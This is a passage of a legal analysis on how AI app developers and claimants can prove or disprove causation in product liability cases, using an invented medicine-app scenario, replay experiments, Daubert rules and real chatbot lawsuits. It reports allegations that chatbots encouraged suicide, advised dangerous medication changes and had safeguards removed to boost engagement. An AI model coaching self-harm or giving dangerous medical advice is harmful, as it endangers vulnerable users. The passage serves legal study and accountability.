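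A defendant usually needs to prove that the model never trained on certain material. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), earlier statistical systems can usually establish only that a model did use some data, while the paper's own method is meant to prove either that it did or that it did not. If the method works for commercial models, a developer could use it to settle an accusation that the app was trained on the withdrawn leaflet. The same proof could not show that the remaining data was harmless, since a certificate for the owl experiment would accurately list only numbers.

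## Showing that something else caused the harm

A developer that cannot prove its app was safe may still be able to prove that the defect did not cause the injury. In the medicine case, the claim can succeed only if the weak safeguards led the app to recommend the double dose and that recommendation put the user in hospital.

Disproving either link is enough, and the developer can sometimes do so with a single line from the log. If the user wrote "I've been taking two since Monday" in the 20th exchange, the advice in the 64th exchange did not start the overdose, although it may have prolonged it. The developer has to disprove causation only where the court presumes it.

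### Rival causes and the records for each

*How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by Arnold & Porter lawyers who defend companies, predicts that defendants in chatbot cases will blame earlier mental illness, outside stress and other people's actions. It also predicts that some will argue the user misused the product or got around its safeguards.

| Rival cause | Link it would break | Developer's records | Records that others hold |
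|---|---|---|---|
| The user took more than the app advised | Answer to injury | Full conversation, including any warnings | Pharmacy refills, a count of the remaining tablets |
| The user's heart or kidney disease | Answer to injury | What the user had told the app about it | Medical history, blood tests on admission |
| A deployer's changes to the app | Defect to answer | The version supplied and the changes it allowed | The deployer's instructions, with dates |
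| An attack by a third party | Defect to answer | Retrieved documents, security logs | A forensic copy of the user's phone |
| Advice from a forum, a relative or another chatbot | Answer to injury | When the user first mentioned a double dose | Browser history, other conversations, witnesses |

Blood tests could be especially useful for some heart medicines, such as digoxin, whose levels hospitals can measure. A level that fits the ordinary dose would suggest that the user never followed the app's advice. A high level would be less conclusive, because failing kidneys can let digoxin build up even at the ordinary dose.

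The claimant controls much of this evidence. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, the developer can ask only for what is necessary and proportionate. A request for three months of pharmacy records is more likely to succeed than one for a lifetime of medical notes. Article 10 contains no presumption against a claimant who withholds evidence, so if the user has wiped their phone, the consequences depend on national law.

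### Changing one factor in a replay

In a variant of the medicine case, a pharmacy chain licenses the app for its customers and adds its own instructions, including one not to send customers to a doctor unless they ask. The developer blames that instruction for the dangerous answer.

A controlled replay can test this. It runs the recorded conversation many times, changes one factor and keeps everything else the same.

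1. Both sides' experts agree on the app version, the settings and what counts as a dangerous answer.
2. They generate the 64th answer 1,000 times with the pharmacy's instructions in place, as the chain sold the app.
3. They generate it another 1,000 times without those instructions.
4. Doctors score all 2,000 answers without knowing which set each came from.

Suppose the doctors find 40 dangerous answers with the instructions and 2 without them. If the instructions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion attempts. Removing the instructions prevented 38 of the 40 dangerous answers, or 95%. That percentage is uncertain because only 2 dangerous answers occurred without the instructions. Its 95% range is about 79% to 99%.

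The developer might conclude that the pharmacy was 95% responsible. The experts can check this by also giving the model the same facts in three exchanges instead of 63.

| Dangerous answers in 1,000 replays | Full conversation | Same facts in three exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| With the pharmacy's instructions | 40 | 3 |
| Without them | 2 | 0 |

Shortening the conversation prevents 37 of the 40 dangerous answers, or 92.5%. By the developer's reasoning, the app's weakness in long conversations would then be 92.5% responsible and the pharmacy 95%, which adds up to 187.5%. The total exceeds 100% because most of the dangerous answers needed both causes, so removing either one prevented them. A court can learn from the replay what would have prevented the answer, but it can't divide the blame from the replay alone, because that depends partly on who should have guarded against bad instructions.

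The two remaining failures also do not show that the app was safe without the pharmacy. They are consistent with a failure rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%, and that range applies only to this point in this conversation.

The comparison is also weakened because the app wrote its first 63 answers under the pharmacy's instructions, and those answers remain in the model's input after the experts delete the instructions. The two failures may therefore be a leftover effect of the instructions. The experts could remove that effect by regenerating the whole conversation, but they would have to guess how the user would have replied. They could also delete only the sentence about doctors, since a pharmacy probably wouldn't have run the app with no instructions.

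### Who pays when several people contributed

In the EU, the 95% figure may not change what the developer owes the user, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The replay could matter more in a dispute between the two companies. The pharmacy chain also counts as a manufacturer if it sells the app under its own name or substantially modifies it outside the developer's control. The user can then claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. An app maker can't seek a contribution from a small software supplier if it waived that right in their contract.

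The developer would be in a much better position if it could show that the pharmacy's change created the defect. The developer has a complete defence if the app was safe until someone outside its control altered it. But control includes changes that the developer authorised or consented to, and a developer that gives customers a box for their own instructions has consented to many of the changes they make with it. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and alters or increases the danger.

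The user's own fault, by contrast, can reduce the award. Suppose the user's losses total €100,000, and a court attributes 20% of the blame to the user, 50% to the pharmacy and 30% to the developer. Under the directive the developer could owe €80,000, rather than the €30,000 it would owe if each defendant paid only for its own share.

American states differ on whether a defendant must pay for all of the harm or only its share, and Florida generally limits a defendant to its share. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla had to pay $42.6 million in compensation, which was its 33% share of about $129 million. Under Article 13 of the EU Product Liability Directive, the driver's distraction would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims, because the driver was a third party.

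The directive does not define fault, and trusting an app that invites trust is weak evidence of fault. Under Article 13, the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible also counts. Read literally, this does not include people who are responsible for the injured person, so a parent's poor supervision would not obviously reduce a teenager's claim.

### The probability of causation

Some heart patients are hospitalized whatever dose they take. If the user's own records do not establish why the user was hospitalized, experts may turn to studies of similar patients.

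Suppose that 10 in 1,000 such patients go into hospital within a month on the ordinary dose and 30 in 1,000 on a double dose. The relative risk, RR, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, here 3. Of the 30 patients, 10 would have gone into hospital anyway, so the double dose accounts for 20, or about 67%. In general:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If the double dose raised admissions only from 10 to 14, the RR would be 1.4 and the probability 29%. An RR of 2 gives exactly 50%, which is why some American courts look for a doubled risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, partly because the families' experts could not show that it more than doubled the risk.

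With a relative risk of 1.4, a claimant who had to prove causation would normally lose. If the court presumes causation, the developer must instead prove that something else caused the harm. Based on the same study, the chance of that is 71%, which might be enough in an Irish court but probably not in a German one.

The formula assumes that the study measured the effect of the dose and not some other difference between the two groups. It also assumes that a double dose never keeps anyone out of hospital, but doctors sometimes double a dose because it helps. If doubling prevented 5 of the 10 ordinary admissions and caused 25 new ones, the total would still be 30 and the RR still 3, but the dose would have caused 25 of the 30, or 83%. The formula can also give too low a figure if the dose brings forward an admission that would have happened later anyway.

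Even a sound group figure may be wrong for one patient. In the invented figures below, the overall RR is still 3.

| Patients | Number | Admissions on ordinary dose | Admissions on double dose | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function | 100 | 2 | 16 | 88% |
| Normal kidney function | 900 | 8 | 14 | 43% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 67% |

The 67% figure is not accurate for either kind of patient, and the figure for a user with healthy kidneys is below 50%. Dividing the patients further by age or other medicines would change the figures again, and each side has a reason to choose the division that helps its case. The formula also starts from the double dose, so it doesn't show whether the user would have taken that dose without the app.

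Courts do not always decide liability by the formula. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), asbestos at an English factory had raised a worker's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, by 18%. The formula gives a 15% probability that this exposure caused the cancer, but the UK Supreme Court held the employer liable under a special rule for mesothelioma, because scientists could not identify which exposure had caused it.

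### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The company's answer, filed on 25 November, is the fullest example so far of a chatbot developer arguing that something else caused a death.

OpenAI argued that a full reading of the conversations shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It pointed out that Raine had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it. Raine had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

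An earlier condition makes it more plausible that the harm would have occurred anyway, but it can also make a person more vulnerable to the product, as poor kidney function did in the invented figures. OpenAI would need evidence that the conversations added little to the existing risk, and no study can measure that reliably for one teenager. Under California law, the family has to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, not that it was the only cause. OpenAI may get more help from a traditional American rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation, though that rule has exceptions.

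Raine's parents also dispute the direction of causation. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from the people who supported him. If so, his isolation was partly an effect of the product, and OpenAI could not fairly count it as a separate cause.

OpenAI's other main point was that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The family relied on different counts. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

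None of these totals proves much by itself. The 1,275 mentions may include the referrals, since a message offering a crisis line may well contain the word. The totals also don't show when the 100 referrals came or whether they appeared alongside harmful advice. Even if each referral answered a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would have received no referral. The referrals also support part of the family's case, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and then continued the conversation.

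In its court filing, OpenAI also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam.

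This looks like the weakest of OpenAI's arguments. California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee. OpenAI evidently foresaw this use, since it wrote a rule against it and built a system to detect it. California juries can still reduce a product liability award for a user's own fault, but breaking the terms of service is a poor measure of fault in a 16-year-old in distress.

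The parents have since made a stronger allegation about how the defect led to the output. In their amended complaint, summarized in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they accuse the company of twice removing suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. If OpenAI still has the earlier and later versions, experts could replay the recorded conversations on both and compare how often each gives harmful answers.

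### Where the chatbot cases stand

No jury had decided *Raine* by early December 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with other lawsuits in February, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, and OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

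In the real case closest to the invented one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Epilepsy can also kill patients who take their medicine as prescribed, so the timing of her death, the pharmacy records and any blood tests could matter more than evidence from inside the model.

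A Florida pastor's claim depends instead on what he would have done without the advice. He alleges that ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes relatives urging him to see a doctor. OpenAI could use their messages to argue that he ignored good advice, while he could use them to argue that he would have followed it if ChatGPT had not persuaded him otherwise. He would also need medical evidence that earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism.

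Google also pointed to referrals when Jonathan Gavalas's father sued over his son's suicide. The company responded that its Gemini chatbot had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times (Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

Other defences concern a third party's crime. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even under Article 13, a developer could argue that such a deliberate crime left no causal link between its product and the harm.

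Eight state attorneys general avoided much of this difficulty when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Dangerous medical advice is one of their examples, but a state may be able to prove that a claim was misleading without proving what caused any one person's injury.

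Trials over social media suggest how juries may approach causation. In March 2026, a jury found that negligence in the design and operation of Instagram and YouTube had been a substantial factor in a user's harm (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). Before the next round of trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence may identify a real alternative cause, but it may also simply lead jurors to blame the family.

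### How each side could shape the evidence

A party can mislead with accurate replays by choosing which comparison to report. In the pharmacy example, the developer would show that removing the instructions cut the dangerous answers from 40 to 2. The claimant would show that shortening the conversation cut them from 40 to 3. The court needs all four results. It also needs to know how many other factors the experts tested. If a developer tests 20 irrelevant changes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to matter, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent cause.

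Quoting selectively is even easier. OpenAI objected that the original complaint in *Raine* included selective portions of the chats, and the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder. The judge can therefore check either side's selection against the full transcripts, which the public cannot see.

Word counts can also mislead. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his father's statement that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. OpenAI could name the book as another source of those ideas. The order of the messages might settle the dispute because,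 unlike the word count, it shows who raised each idea first. A fairer summary would have readers who do not know which side is paying them sort every message into categories that both sides had agreed on.

Usage statistics can suggest a cause where there is none. Suppose that 5% of patients with severe heart disease and 1% of those with mild disease go into hospital each year, whether or not they use the app. If 80% of the app's users have severe disease but only 20% of non-users do, then 4.2% of users and 1.8% of non-users go into hospital. The relative risk is 2.3 and the formula gives a probability of causation of 57%, even though the app caused none of the hospital admissions.

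The same effect can hide real harm. If the app doubled everyone's risk, but 80% of its users had mild disease and 80% of non-users had severe disease, 3.6% of users would go into hospital compared with 4.2% of non-users, and the app would look protective. A developer could hide more of the harm by counting everyone who ever opened the app as a user. Comparing patients with equally severe disease, and counting how many long conversations each of them had, would correct much of this, but it requires combining usage data, which the developer usually holds, with diagnoses held by hospitals.

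## Making the evidence admissible and believable

In the United States, a judge can exclude an expert's evidence before the jury hears it, which may leave the developer with nothing to rebut the presumption. European judges exclude far less evidence, but they often rely on an expert they have chosen themselves, who may disagree with the developer's expert.

### Daubert and Rule 702

For decades, American judges followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case involving an early lie detector, and admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant field generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court replaced that rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), an earlier stage of the morning-sickness drug litigation. Federal judges now decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. They consider whether it can be tested, how often it errs, whether other specialists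 have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it, but no single factor is decisive.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. The table applies the Daubert factors to two statements that the medicine app's developer might want an expert to make.

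| Factor | "At most 0.1% of medicine conversations contain a dangerous answer" | "The model has no tendency to give in to pressure about doses" |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | The claimant's expert can run new conversations and count the failures | An expert needs the weights, but can plant a fault in a copy to see whether the method finds it |
| Error rate | If the true rate were 0.1%, 3,000 tests would all be clean 5% of the time. The scorer's mistakes need a separate check | It changes with the tool, the layer and the threshold |
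| Peer review | Textbooks explain the formula, but outsiders have rarely seen the test conversations | Journals and conferences cover some methods, while companies publish others on their own websites |
| Acceptance | Statisticians accept the formula for random, independent tests | Researchers use the tools to find leads, and even Anthropic's own team has reservations about them |

A judge would probably accept the formula behind the first statement, but the developer would have trouble applying it because its 3,000 tests used short conversations and the disputed answer came in the 64th exchange. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges reject an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The expert should either limit the claim to short conversations or test long ones.

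The second statement is much more likely to fail. The same expert could say more narrowly that deleting a pasted prescription reduced the dangerous answers from 15 in 500 replays to none. That result comes from an ordinary controlled experiment, which a judge can assess without deciding whether anyone understands how neural networks work.

When the Daubert case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. Tests from February 2027 would therefore have an advantage over identical tests that the developer ran after the complaint.

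State courts have their own rules. New York still follows *Frye*. California requires general acceptance for new scientific techniques and also lets judges exclude speculative opinions, so a new interpretability tool could be hard to introduce in the lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco.

A judge may also test a system directly. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a financial calculation. The New York judge put the same question to Copilot on three computers and got three different answers, from $948,209.63 to just over $951,000. This showed that the answers varied, but three runs provide little evidence of how often a system is badly wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed New York's rules and guidance on legal AI and found that they call for error rates nobody has measured, then rely on training, checklists and human review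 instead. A developer does the same when it answers a question about failure rates by listing its procedures.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a machine's conclusion without one. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered "without an expert witness", according to the text quoted by Law360. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

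The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for public comment until 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. No version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, arguing that existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

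Even if the rule existed, it would probably not cover the medicine app's replayed answers, because they are offered as examples of the disputed behaviour, much like film of a brake test, and not as expert opinion. But when a scoring program labels an answer dangerous, or a tool describes a model's activations in words, the output replaces the opinion of a cardiologist or an interpretability expert. The developer should call a witness who can defend those outputs under Rule 702.

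### Court-appointed experts and readable evidence in Europe

German judges choose the technical expert, write the questions and direct the work. The parties can object to an expert who appears biased, question the expert at a hearing and ask for a second report if the first is inadequate. A report the developer commissioned counts as part of the developer's own argument, though the judge has to address any serious contradiction between it and the court expert's report. American federal judges can appoint experts under Rule 706 but seldom do.

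The party with the burden of proof usually pays the advance on the expert's fee, and the loser bears the cost in the end. Once a German court has presumed a defect, the developer will normally have to pay the advance.

An expert's findings can depend on how the questions are worded. An expert can answer "How often does the June version recommend more than the maximum dose at this point in the conversation?", but "Was the app defective?" is a legal question for the judge. The court may need both a cardiologist to judge the dose and a computer scientist to judge the sampling, since neither can do both. An independent computer scientist could be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to examine a large model have worked for a developer or alongside one.

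In Germany, an injured person can also ask a court for an expert report before suing, for example on the cause of an injury. French law has a similar procedure. Article 9(7) of the directive leaves national rules on pre-trial disclosure in place. But these expert procedures are of limited use if the expert cannot access the model.

Under Article 9(6) of the European Union's directive, a court can order a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. The user's lawyers could ask for searchable test conversations, a dated list of app versions and an explanation of every field in the logs. They should also ask for the raw files, because a readable summary gives the developer another chance to choose what to include.

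The directive does not settle whether a defect is presumed when the developer discloses all the evidence in an unusable form. Article 10 presumes a defect when a defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9(1), but it does not mention orders under Article 9(6). The developer could argue that it had disclosed the files, though a judge might reasonably find that giving the claimant files they cannot read does not count as disclosure.

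### Evidence that only the developer can produce

The claimant cannot repeat a test that requires the app's weights, hidden instructions or filter settings. Courts and parties have four main remedies, and each can fail.

**Supervised access.** The claimant's expert can work inside the developer's systems, as Michael Barr did with Toyota's source code. Computing may cost less than people and security. Replaying a 16,000-token conversation 1,000 times involves about 16 million input tokens, which would cost $80 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. A developer might require a visiting expert to follow precautions like those in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which include computers that run only approved programs, access limited to authorised transcripts, and monitoring for unusual activity.

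The developer could supply the wrong version of the system or read the expert's queries to learn the claimant's strategy. The expert should compare the hash of the weights with one recorded before the incident, and the court can have a neutral person hold the query logs.

The claimant may also have to disclose its own tests. In *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic*, music publishers had tested Anthropic's model before suing and relied on some of the prompts and outputs. The court noted that relying on such material can waive its protection, as it can for a privileged red-team report. If the claimant's expert quotes three bad answers from 500 replays, the defendant will probably demand the other 497.

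**Joint test plans.** Suppose the developer says the app gives a dangerous answer at the disputed point in 0.5% of replays, and the claimant says 2%. The experts could agree to run 500 replays and to treat five or fewer dangerous answers as supporting the developer, and six or more as supporting the claimant. The test would favour the claimant about 4% of the time if the developer is right, and the developer about 7% of the time if the claimant is right. A judge applying Daubert would then have known error rates for the test.

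A joint plan takes weeks of negotiation, and each side gives up the chance to withhold a bad result. The experts may also agree on an easy compromise, such as testing conversations of 20 exchanges, that doesn't address the dispute.

A judge can issue a confidentiality order limiting who reads the evidence, but lawyers tend to mark too much of it as secret. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes an "epidemic of oversealing" by both sides early in the copyright case. The judge denied every pending request for secrecy, then gave the parties a second chance to narrow their redactions. In the music publishers' case, Concord Music (2025), which had an obvious interest in the point, quotes the judge in a filing as finding a clear problem of "over-designation" by Anthropic. Arguing over what should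 be secret takes up lawyers' time, and an order that is too strict can keep a document from the only expert able to understand it.

Still, disclosing evidence in confidence is usually better than refusing to disclose it. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told a House of Commons committee on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted version of an outside review. White accepted that this made the reviewers' work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent the company from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A developer that refused a European court's request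 in the same way would risk a presumption of defect.

Before release, and before any dispute arises, the developer can send hashes of its test plan, model and filter settings to an outside timestamping service. It can also deposit a full copy of the app with a custodian. The hashes cost almost nothing, while a deposited copy needs expensive protection against theft. A developer could cheat by depositing ten different plans and later producing only the one that went well, so the custodian should number every deposit and give the court the complete list.

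### Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

A reviewer who was inside the company before the incident could avoid some of these problems. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. In the medicine case, a reviewer present in February could testify about what the developer's staff knew at the time, whether or not that helped the developer.

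Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff of the non-profit METR. The six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

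| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk-assessment teams use | Agreed separately. Six Apollo staff have four months, while Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data and legally privileged material | Confidential information. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable |
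| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may criticise the redactions | Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce accepts none, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |

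The redaction terms for METR at Anthropic come from the company's announcement, as quoted in Sizov's (2026) report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Apollo's terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR prepared its first major report from inside Anthropic under less favourable conditions than the announcement suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The work began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

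Unlike the other three at OpenAI, Goodfire does its assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A claimant would ask a Goodfire witness about both the arrangement and the report.

More outside reviews are coming. The six companies in the White House's voluntary accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors will start before part of what they should check is settled. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises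 the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Most makers of health apps are too small for either scheme.

### Whether a court would treat such reviewers as independent

Rule 702 does not require experts to be independent. Each side pays its own experts, and the other side tells the jury about it. An outside report is usually hearsay unless its author testifies. Under Rule 705, a cross-examiner can make an expert disclose the facts behind an opinion, so if the developer had redacted a reviewer's best evidence, the reviewer would be a poor witness unless the developer released that evidence to the other side, probably under a confidentiality order.

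The developer can make a fair case for METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, and Anthropic cannot block its reports. It has also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

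In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organisations are too close socially. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

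Companies also choose who reviews them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute in September. That does not suggest the model was unsafe, but if a court sees only the reviews a company accepted, the company has selected which reviews the court sees.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a fully independent reviewer would have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and few standardised company claims to verify. An auditor of company accounts at least has accounting rules to apply.

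A judge would probably trust METR more than the developer's employees and less than an expert appointed by the court. If a German court tried to appoint METR in a case against Anthropic, the claimant would have good grounds to object. For the medicine app, the subject of the review may matter more than the reviewer's independence. METR and the four assessors are studying risks such as deception and loss of control, and a clean report on those risks is almost no evidence about how the app handles heart drugs.

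### A checklist in order of time

Before release, the developer should:

- lodge the test plan and the hashes of the complete app with an outside service
- test conversations as long as real ones, and keep every run
- get the model's supplier to identify the exact version and keep it available
- record who approved the release and what evidence they had read.

A likely mistake is writing the test plan after seeing the first results. An opponent can detect this by comparing the plan's timestamp with the date of the earliest run in the evaluation logs.

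During operation, it should:

- date every change to the weights, instructions and filters
- repeat the safety tests after each change, with some new conversations
- send reports of injury to someone who has the authority to change the app.

Developers' most likely mistake is to treat an update as too small to retest. The claimant's expert will compare the dates of updates and complaints, and replay the same conversation on the versions before and after each update.

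In the first days after an incident, it should:

- suspend deletion of the user's conversations, and ask the supplier in writing to do the same
- copy the app as it stood, including its filters, stored memory and retrieved documents
- avoid explaining the cause in public until the replays are complete.

The defendant should save the version of the app that failed before repairing it. A quick repair is right for other users, but it is disastrous for the defence if the opponent asks for a replay on the failed version and nobody saved it. The user should save an export of the whole conversation, the remaining tablets and their packaging. The user's lawyer should also ask the hospital to keep any blood samples, because laboratories often discard them within days.

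In litigation, the developer should:

- decide whether to contest the trigger, rebut the presumed fact or do both
- agree on a test plan with the other side before either expert starts
- disclose unfavourable runs along with the favourable ones
- give each expert a question that the expert's data can answer.

An expert who claims too much is the most likely threat to the developer's case at this stage. If the expert testifies that 3,000 clean tests prove the medicine app safe, the claimant's lawyer can easily undermine that testimony by asking how many of the tests ran past 50 exchanges.
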